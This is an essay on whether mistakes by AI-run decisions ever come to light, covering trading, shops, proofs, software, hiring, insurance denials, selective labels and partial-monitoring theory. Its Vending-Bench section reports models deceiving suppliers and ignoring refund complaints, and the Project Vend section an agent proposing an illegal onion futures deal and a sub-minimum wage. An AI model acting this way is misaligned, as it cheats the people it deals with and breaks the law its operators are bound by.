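1. Does an outcome event occur? Something has to happen that would have happened differently if the decision had been right. A loan falls due, but a needless filling may never cause trouble. Sometimes the decision itself prevents the event, as when an employer rejects an applicant and never sees her work, a problem known as selective labels.

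2. Who sees it? An event becomes an error signal only when it reaches someone who can change the decision or the way of making it. A patient who gets worse may go to another doctor, and the first doctor, hearing nothing, may assume that the treatment worked.

3. Is that observer independent? A fund manager who values his own loans isn't. An AI system that checks another may not be either, even if different companies run them, because systems that learned from similar data can make correlated errors, mistakes they share and so fail to catch in each other.

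4. Can anyone trace the result to the decision? Crime may fall because of better policing or because more people have jobs. Comparing many similar cases can help, as it does with loans, but only if someone has recorded what was decided in each case and can rule out other causes.

5. Does it arrive in time to matter? The answer depends on how fast the decisions come as well as on how slow the feedback is. A person who makes two decisions a day and waits six months for the first result has repeated a mistake at most about 360 times. An AI system that makes a thousand a day could have repeated it some 180,000 times.

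## Which AI-run activities have a settlement event, and which have none?

A trader who buys the wrong share can see the loss the same afternoon, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses someone a benefit may never hear of the mistake if the claimant gives up. The table below applies the five questions to fourteen kinds of work. The delays are rough judgements.

| Activity | Event that can expose a mistake | Who sees it, and are they independent? | Can anyone trace it to a decision? | How late is it? | What does it miss? |
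|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | The price moves or the position closes | Trader and broker; other traders set the price | Usually | Seconds to years | Rare losses that haven't happened yet |
| Running a shop | The cash balance falls | Owner; customers and suppliers supply the evidence | Partly | Days to weeks | Broken laws, cheated suppliers |
| Formally checked proofs | A program rejects a step | Anyone who runs the program | Yes, to the line | Hours | Novelty, importance, clarity |
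| Software | A test fails or the program crashes | Developers and users | Often | Seconds to months | Unexploited security flaws, code that is hard to change |
| Advertising | A customer buys, or doesn't | Advertiser, often through the seller of the ad | Only with a comparison group | Days to weeks | Sales that would have happened anyway |
| Logistics | A delivery is late or stock is left over | Customer or shop | Usually | Hours to weeks | Wasteful routes, sales lost to empty shelves |
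| Research | Reviewers reject it or others can't reproduce it | Reviewers and rival teams | With effort | Months to decades | Better questions that nobody asked |
| Hiring | A new employee does badly | Employer | Partly | Months | Good applicants turned away |
| Benefit decisions | An appeal or audit | Tribunal or auditor | Yes, if one takes place | Months to years | Wrong refusals that nobody appeals |
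| Content moderation | An appeal or complaint | Often the platform itself | Yes, for each post | Hours to weeks | Errors that nobody reports |
| Advice | The client's plan fails | Client, but often not the adviser | Rarely | Days to decades | What other advice would have achieved |
| Policy drafting | The policy has bad results | Officials and the public | Rarely | Years | What another policy would have achieved |
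| Compliance review | An inspection, fine or lawsuit | Regulator or court | Usually | Months to years | Undetected breaches, lawful deals blocked |
| Checking other AI systems | An approved system fails | Its users or victims | Only with good records | Unpredictable | Errors that both systems share |

The table describes the work, whether people or AI do it. Public accounts document AI doing much of the work, with help from people, in a small shop, a software rewrite and a large batch of mathematical proofs. For hiring, benefit decisions and the rows below them, the table shows what an organisation would face if it handed most of its decisions to AI, but it doesn't show that organisations have already done so.

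### Trading and running a shop

Trading has one of the strongest error signals, but a bad strategy can still look good for years if its losses are rare. Suppose a trading system earns 1 unit in most months but has a 2% chance each month of losing 60 units instead. It loses 0.22 units a month on average (0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 60), yet it has nearly an even chance of going three years without a losing month.

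A shop has a simpler signal, its cash balance. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, manage the stock and set the prices at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

The losses led to changes. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius then ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals.

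Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the profits alone which change worked. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive. This agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

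The cash balance did reveal plain overspending. When the Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a similar shop, the agents started with $1,000 and ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

But a cash balance doesn't show whether a deal is legal. An Anthropic employee asked Claudius to fix a price now for onions in January, and the shop's AI chief executive drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side to pay the other the difference between that and the January price. If onions had risen to $0.75, the shop would have lost $40, just as it would on a legal contract. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the ban. Claudius also offered an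 employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague objected.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates this kind of business. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, September 2026) reports averages over several runs. GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 finished with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

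Even a cash score is noisy over so few runs. Andon Labs reports a margin of about $2,100 either side of Opus 5's average, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and its successor.

The score also rewards some bad conduct. All three models new in September deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5, which had set a record a few weeks earlier, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. In a real shop, some of these suppliers and customers would sue or take their business elsewhere, so part of the cost would eventually reach the cash balance. The simulation stops after a year, so a supplier the model cheats in the last week has little time to affect the score.

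### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and it can be quick. OpenAI said in September 2026 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

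However, Lean checks the proof in the code, which may differ from the proof in the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which gives −1 at x = 0 where the true value is 1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors in the Lean version and Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

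Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one step the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker statement. They claim only that the Lean check can't show the paper's proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

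In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

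The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the correction shows that the company can catch some of its own mistakes, but it is little evidence of how well outsiders can catch the rest.

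Results without a Lean version still have to be checked by a mathematician who has time to read them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An error in a manuscript that interests nobody could go unnoticed for a long time.

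Mathematicians also want to know whether a result is new and whether they can learn from it, and Lean checks neither. Scientific American reports that a proof by GPT-6 Astra was less novel than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician found an October manuscript so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The correctness of a result can therefore be settled within hours while mathematicians still dispute whether it is new or whether they can learn from it.

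Outsiders can't yet test some proofs. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Software, advertising and logistics

Bun is a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of the result.

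Automated tests suit a rewrite well because the new program should mostly do what the old one did. A difference in output usually points to a mistake, and a test can reveal it in seconds. Daily use provides another check, because users would complain quickly if the new program crashed often. In July 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in the installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the Rust version of Bun was already running on millions of devices.

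A security flaw can go unnoticed because the program works normally until someone exploits it, which may happen years later or never. Tests can look for known kinds of flaw, but passing them doesn't rule out other kinds.

Developers spend extra hours whenever they add a feature to code that is hard to change, but they can't tell how long the work would have taken with better code unless someone maintains a second version. The public evidence on Bun's engineering quality includes a good deal of opinion. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner used to rush into problems he wasn't ready for, with mediocre engineering results. But Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, and he was describing work done years before the rewrite.

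No test of Bun's output would show how easily its developers could maintain the new code without Fable, the AI model. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that American export controls made Fable unavailable for a time.

Advertising has plenty of outcome events, but they are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement and 30 of them buy the product. If 26 people buy in a similar group of 1,000 who didn't see it, the advertisement produced about 4 sales, not 30. An AI system that chooses who sees the advertisement can raise the count of 30 by picking people who were going to buy anyway. The advertiser can discover this only by withholding the advertisement from some people at random and losing a few sales. If the company that sells the advertising space also counts the purchases, the advertiser also lacks an independent observer.

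In logistics, a late parcel is a clear mistake with a known date, and the customer usually complains. Stock decisions are harder to judge. If a shop orders 100 sandwiches and sells 80, the manager can count the 20 left over. If it sells all 100, demand might have been 101 or 200, because the shop has no record of the people who found the shelf empty and bought lunch elsewhere. A system that learns only from sales therefore gets a clearer signal when it orders too much than when it orders too little. A delivery route that is 10% longer than necessary leaves even less evidence if every parcel still arrives on time.

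### Research that its intended readers reject

A computer can check some parts of research, such as whether a program runs, but not others, such as whether an experiment answers a worthwhile question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

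The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. They also presented negative results as substantial findings, although their experiments were too small to support them.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked, and those reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. None of the agents' self-reviews recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Like the loss that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed on its balance sheet, the criticism was available in time but did not force a response.

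Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Rerunning one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results. Newer models may do better, but some later evidence suggests the same weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

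Most research never gets such well-informed graders. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that get in. Acceptance is therefore a weak signal. A stronger one, such as a failed replication, comes only if another team tries to reproduce the result.

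### Hiring, benefits and content moderation

An employer that hires 5 people from 500 applicants can observe the work of 1% of them. It may regret hiring one of the five within months, but it won't learn whether a rejected applicant would have been better. This gap exists without AI, but an AI system that does the initial screening can repeat the same mistake across every vacancy.

Benefit decisions have a proper settlement event in the appeal, where a tribunal that didn't make the decision can overturn it. But someone has to appeal, so the number of successful appeals depends on claimants' persistence as well as on the agency's mistakes. If the agency makes appealing harder, it will see fewer of its errors even if it makes just as many. Payments to people who don't qualify leave a record that an auditor can check later, so an agency may find it easier to count money wrongly paid than money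 wrongly refused. Denied insurance claims have a similar imbalance.

Content moderation produces quicker feedback, because the author of a deleted post knows at once that it has gone. But the platform itself often judges the complaint, and the dispute may be about what its rule means. New evidence can settle whether a photograph is fake, but whether a joke was hateful may not be a question of fact. If a second moderator agrees with the first, that shows only that they read the rule the same way.

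### Advice, policy and compliance

Advice from an AI system can have a settlement event on one question and none on another, even within the same conversation. If the system gives a client the wrong deadline for her tax return, she gets a penalty and knows why. If it tells her to leave her job, she may be unhappy two years later and unable to tell whether staying would have been worse. Often neither outcome reaches the system, because she has no reason to report it.

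Policy drafting is similar, but slower. A reference to the wrong clause causes trouble as soon as an official tries to apply it. A poorly designed subsidy may take years to produce visibly poor results. By then ministers will have amended it and the economy will have changed, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the result came from the draft. Comparing regions that adopted different policies can help if the regions were similar beforehand.

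In compliance review, the rules are often clear. The onion contract was illegal whatever it earned, and one informed colleague was enough to stop it. If nobody had recognised the problem, the contract would have gone ahead, and a regulator might never have looked at a deal worth $260. Wrongly blocking a lawful deal is even harder to detect, because there is no contract for an inspector to examine and the lost profit never appears in any account. A reviewer that learns only from fines will therefore tend to become too strict, while one that is rarely inspected may become too lax without detecting the change.

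### Checking other AI systems

A second AI system can be a useful critic, especially when a person can verify its criticism. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for differences between OpenAI's paper and the Lean code. In under four minutes, it found a step with four derivatives in one and five in the other. It gave the page and line numbers, so a mathematician can check whether it is right.

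When the checker approves the work, there is usually nothing so specific to look at. The work may be sound, or the checker may have missed the same error, as happened when Claudius and its chief executive both welcomed the onion contract. Testers can measure the checker by inserting known errors and counting how many it finds, but this gives little evidence about kinds of error they didn't think of.

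Disagreement between models doesn't settle the matter either. The ACS article reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about OpenAI's October results, described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". Another OpenAI model had produced that result, so someone still had to read the proof.

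## What if a decision removes the evidence that it was wrong?

A lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, just as an employer never sees the work of the applicants it rejected. Both discover only the mistakes they made in accepting someone.

### Learning only from the people you accept

This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome (the "label" in machine learning) only for cases it decided one way. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem in 2017. Medical statisticians had studied a close relative, verification bias, since at least 1983. If only patients who screen positive get the definitive test, doctors can count the false alarms but not the cases the screening missed.

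Bail is a common example. A risk tool predicts whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, but *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that the court can observe this only for defendants whom a judge released. The court therefore sees the mistakes of lenient judges, but not the mistake of jailing a defendant who would have turned up. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child-maltreatment hotline, where the lenient mistakes are hidden instead. Staff learn the outcome only for calls they investigate, so they see needless investigations but can miss a child who needed one.

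The gap would matter less if the people a lender accepts were like the people it rejects. Suppose 100 self-employed people apply for a one-year loan. A loan officer meets them all and lends to the 20 whose order books impress her, and 2 of those 20 default. Her database records that they are self-employed but nothing about their order books. A model trained on the database will estimate a 10% default rate for self-employed people. If 24 of the other 80 would have defaulted, the true rate is 26%.

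The data alone can't correct the model. They contain 2 defaults and 80 unknowns, so the true default rate could be anything from 2% to 82%. The range would be just as wide with a hundred times as many applicants if the officer still accepted a fifth of them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker saw something that the data omit. Getting a single answer requires assuming that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people who look the same in the data, and that every kind of person had some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom every expert would reject never enter the data.

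A lender that updates its rules as results come in also can't discover that it was wrong to stop lending to a group, because it gets no more results from that group. Suppose a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 40, so lending pays as long as fewer than 20% of borrowers default. Florists default 15% of the time, but the lender doesn't know this, so it tries lending to ten of them. There is about an 18% chance that three or more will default. If the lender then stops lending to florists, it will go on believing that they are bad risks. If florists were in fact bad risks and the first ten happened to repay, the lender would keep lending to them and soon find out.

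Competition offers some protection. If five lenders each made their own ten loans, the chance that all five would stop lending to florists would be about 1 in 5,000. A florist refused by one lender could try another. If all five bought the same model, trained on the same ten loans, the chance would be 18% again.

### A harmful model that looks accurate

A hospital usually learns what happened to its patients, whatever its doctors decided, but not how the same patients would have done under the other treatment. Without that comparison, a harmful model can look good. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen.

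In their main example, a hypothetical medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients, but the side effects are severe and experts advise treating fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them and keeps the therapy for patients with a better outlook. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

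Some invented numbers show the effect. Of 100 patients, half have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 35 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50 |

The new policy causes 15 extra deaths. Its effect on the model's apparent accuracy can be measured with the AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here, the AUC is the chance that the model gives a better score to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

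With only two kinds of patient, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors for whom the model predicted a good outcome and the share of those who died for whom it predicted a bad one.

Before: (40/65 + 25/35) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.66

After: (40/50 + 40/50) ÷ 2 = 0.80

So the model looks considerably better after the centre starts using it, because withdrawing treatment has made its gloomy predictions come true more often.

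A decision can also remove the evidence that it was right. Suppose a model labels 50 people as being at high risk of a heart attack and 50 as being at low risk. Without treatment, 20 of the high-risk group and 10 of the low-risk group would have one. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, so each group has 10 heart attacks and the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy would scrap it, even though it had helped prevent 10 heart attacks.

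Calibration is a different test, which a model passes if about 50% of patients survive when it predicts 50%. The radiotherapy model fails because it predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of them now survive. That should prompt someone to ask what changed, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that the usual advice is to update a model whose performance has shifted. The updated model would predict 20%, be perfectly calibrated from then on, and give the centre even more reason to withhold treatment.

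There is a proof that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either the model changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference to the outcome. Steady calibration is therefore a poor reason to think a model is helping.

These proofs cover a simple setting with one treatment, two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that the problem doesn't require unusually strong treatment effects, but they don't document a hospital where it happened. Doctors do follow the practice that the problem depends on, using prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients who seem likely to do badly.

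If the medical centre tracked deaths instead of the model's accuracy, it could notice that they had risen from 35 to 50. Even then, it might attribute the rise to sicker patients or some other change made that year. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Denials that nobody appeals

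When an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for care, the patient usually knows about the refusal and can appeal. If she doesn't, the evidence that the refusal was wrong is lost. American data show how often this happens.

KFF, a health-policy research organisation, examined insurance sold through the federal government's HealthCare.gov website in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The other main source of figures is Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. These insurers often require prior authorization, which is approval for care before the patient receives it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers these decisions in general. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior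 Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's inspector general, covers those about admission to skilled nursing facilities.

| What the insurer refused | Denials that patients or providers appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims from in-network providers, 2024 | About 0.3% | Just over a third |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
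| Medicare Advantage admission to skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |

The rows measure different things. The HealthCare.gov figures concern bills for care that patients had already received, and insurers cited medical necessity in only 5% of denials. Many of the other denials were for administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim, and patients may have had little reason to contest them.

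The skilled nursing figures are the most troubling. Out of 1,000 denials, patients or their providers appealed 180 and won 171. Nobody appealed the other 820, so the insurers could have been wrong anywhere from 17% of the time, if all of those denials were correct, to 99%, if none were. As with the loan officer, the decisions that were checked don't show how many of the others were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If even a quarter of the 820 were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the insurers' mistakes.

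A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer's first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the patient's doctor supplied later. A failed appeal is also weak evidence that the first decision was right if the insurer itself judged the appeal.

Who reviews the appeal may affect how many errors come to light. A denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer in Medicare Advantage, but not on HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025 and 43% on HealthCare.gov. The inspector general has suggested that insurers take the first appeal more seriously when they know an outside review could follow, though the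 two markets also differ in other ways.

The insurer can't tell from its finances that an unappealed denial was wrong. It pays for the 171 admissions it lost on appeal and for none of the other 829. A wrongful denial that nobody contests looks like a saving, leaving aside fines and the cost of handling appeals.

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients made this argument in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program developed by its subsidiary naviHealth. The program predicts how much care a patient will need by comparing her with a database of six million others. According to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, the families allege that it has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth keeps using it because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies this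 and says that medical directors make the coverage decisions and that the program helps staff and families plan care, as The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports.

Both of the families' figures need care. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reversed, so it also has selective labels and can't be the error rate for all denials. The 0.2% is far below the 18% that HHS OIG found for skilled nursing, although OIG counted refused admissions and the lawsuit is largely about insurers ending payment during a stay. OIG also found that insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing denials on appeal, which supports the families' complaint about the denials but doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed to them.

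The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of granting any appeal that reaches the late stages, so that nobody completes the appeals process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). UnitedHealth had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs had not completed that process. If the accusation is true, UnitedHealth was paying its most persistent patients and so avoiding a ruling that might have helped the others.

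In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, both about whether UnitedHealth had kept its contracts. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it meant the program to replace doctors. By late September the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers. A class action could include people who never appealed, so it might bring some of the untested denials before a court.

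Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over nH Predict and says that only physicians make its adverse decisions. Cigna's customers asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people in a suit over a different automated tool (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### When experience can't help

Enough experience would solve some of these problems, but no amount would solve the others. Partial monitoring, a branch of mathematics, provides a way to distinguish the two kinds. It studies repeated decisions in which the information a decision produces may not reveal the loss it causes.

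Two tables define such a problem, which mathematicians call a game. The loss table gives the cost of each decision under each possible state of the world, and the feedback table gives what the decision-maker then observes. For the lender, with the same numbers as before, they look like this when placed side by side:

| Decision | Loss if the borrower would repay | Loss if the borrower would default | Feedback if she would repay | Feedback if she would default |
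|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | 0 | 40 | "Repaid" | "Defaulted" |
| Reject | 10 | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The loss of 10 is the profit that the lender gives up by rejecting someone who would have repaid.

Theorists measure learning by regret. After n decisions, regret is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss from the best single decision repeated throughout:

regret = (sum of actual losses) − (lowest sum from always making the same decision)

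Suppose a lender loses 900 in total, and would have lost 700 by lending to everyone or 1,000 by rejecting everyone. Its regret is 200, the difference between its actual loss and the smaller of those two. If the lender is learning, its regret per decision should shrink towards zero.

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) showed that games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes, apart from degenerate cases. Bartók and colleagues extended the result in 2014 to games with any finite number of outcomes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) dealt with the degenerate cases. The classes differ in how fast regret grows when the decision-maker uses the best strategy and faces the worst sequence of cases. The figures below ignore constants, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful.

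| Class | Regret grows in proportion to | After 10,000 decisions | After 1,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Nothing (it stays at zero) | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √n | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | About 460 | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first three classes, regret per decision falls to zero or starts there. In a hopeless game, it never falls. Suppose a benefits office can approve or refuse each claim, a wrong decision costs 100, and neither decision ever produces any feedback. Compare a case in which every claimant is entitled to the benefit with one in which none is. The office can't learn which case it is in, however many claims it decides, so it must behave the same way in both. If it refuses half of the claims, it loses an average of 50 per claim in either case. Refusing more increases the loss if every claimant is entitled, and refusing fewer increases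 it if none is.

A faster computer or a better learning algorithm wouldn't change this, because the feedback contains nothing to learn from. The theory only rules out improvement through the feedback, so the office could still decide well if it knew the law and had good documents, but it would have no way to discover that it was deciding badly.

The game becomes hard instead of hopeless if the office can also investigate a claim properly, at a loss of 60. Tossing a coin would lose only 50 on average, so investigating is never the best choice for a single claim. But it reveals the truth, which can improve later decisions. If investigating lost less than 50, it would sometimes be the best choice even for a single claim, and the game would be easy.

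Lending belongs in the easy class. The lender has to find out whether lending or rejecting is better, and lending itself reveals whether the borrower repays, so the lender doesn't need a separate and wasteful investigation.

A game's class describes what the best strategy can achieve, but a lender may not follow that strategy. The lender that gave up on florists after three early defaults was playing an easy game. Florists actually default 15% of the time, so each one it rejects costs it an average of 2.5 in lost profit (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40). It had an 18% chance of ending up in that position, so its average regret is about 0.45 per florist for as long as the rule stands. Its regret grows in a straight line, as in a hopeless game, because it chose the one decision that produces no feedback.

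"Easy" also describes only how fast regret grows with the number of rounds. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), the constants missing from the table can be arbitrarily large, so learning in an easy game may still be too slow to be useful. A real lender plays a separate game for each kind of applicant, some of which it sees only a few times a year.

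To find out whether its model is wrong, the lender has to make some loans that the model rejects. If it thinks florists default 30% of the time, it expects to lose 5 on each trial loan, and 100 trials should be enough to tell 30% from 15%. It can make such loans less often as evidence builds up, but it can't stop altogether if conditions might change. It should also choose the florists at random. If a loan officer picks the promising ones, their results will again be weak evidence about the rest. Courts sometimes get similar evidence without an experiment, when they assign cases to judges at random and some judges release more defendants than others.

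Deciding against the model is harder to justify when someone could be badly hurt, as when a judge releases a defendant who may be dangerous. It also doesn't help when neither decision would produce evidence of a mistake. For example, if a benefits office approved a random sample of the claims it would normally refuse, it would learn nothing about its mistakes unless someone then investigated those claims.

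## Does a company's profit expose bad AI work inside it?

If a company's AI systems turn away good job applicants or write poor software, the company should end up selling less or spending more than its rivals, and its profit should fall. On this view, every AI-run activity inside a company has an error signal, even if it comes late. A benefits office, by contrast, can keep refusing valid claims because it has no customers to lose.

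Profit shows when a company as a whole is failing, because a company that loses money for long enough can't pay its debts. It is much less clear that anyone can trace a fall in profit to the decision that caused it.

### Where market prices stop

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each piece of work. A company avoids much of this cost by hiring people and telling them what to do. In Coase's example, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders him to, not because prices have changed.

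A company that does work in-house saves the cost of negotiating with suppliers, but it also gives up the prices those negotiations would have produced. A bakery knows what its loaves sell for, but it doesn't know what its payroll department's work would sell for, because nobody buys it. Some companies have their divisions charge each other for work. But the company sets these prices itself, much as a fund manager values his own Level 3 loans, so they are independent evidence only if the divisions are free to buy elsewhere.

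With AI, a company can do more of its work in-house. *AI Dark Output*, an article from the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a company that replaces a $10,000 human-resources service with its own AI, which does the same work for $10. SemiAnalysis worries that national statistics would record a $9,990 fall in output even though the work still gets done.

The company also loses some information when its bill drops from $10,000 to $10. While it was paying $10,000, somebody had to approve the invoice, a rival supplier could offer a better deal, and the company could sue if the work was bad. The invoice was never strong evidence of quality, since a buyer can overpay for poor advice for years. But it gave managers a reason to ask whether the service was worth the money, and few will spend much time asking that about a $10 bill.

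### Looking for a small effect in a large total

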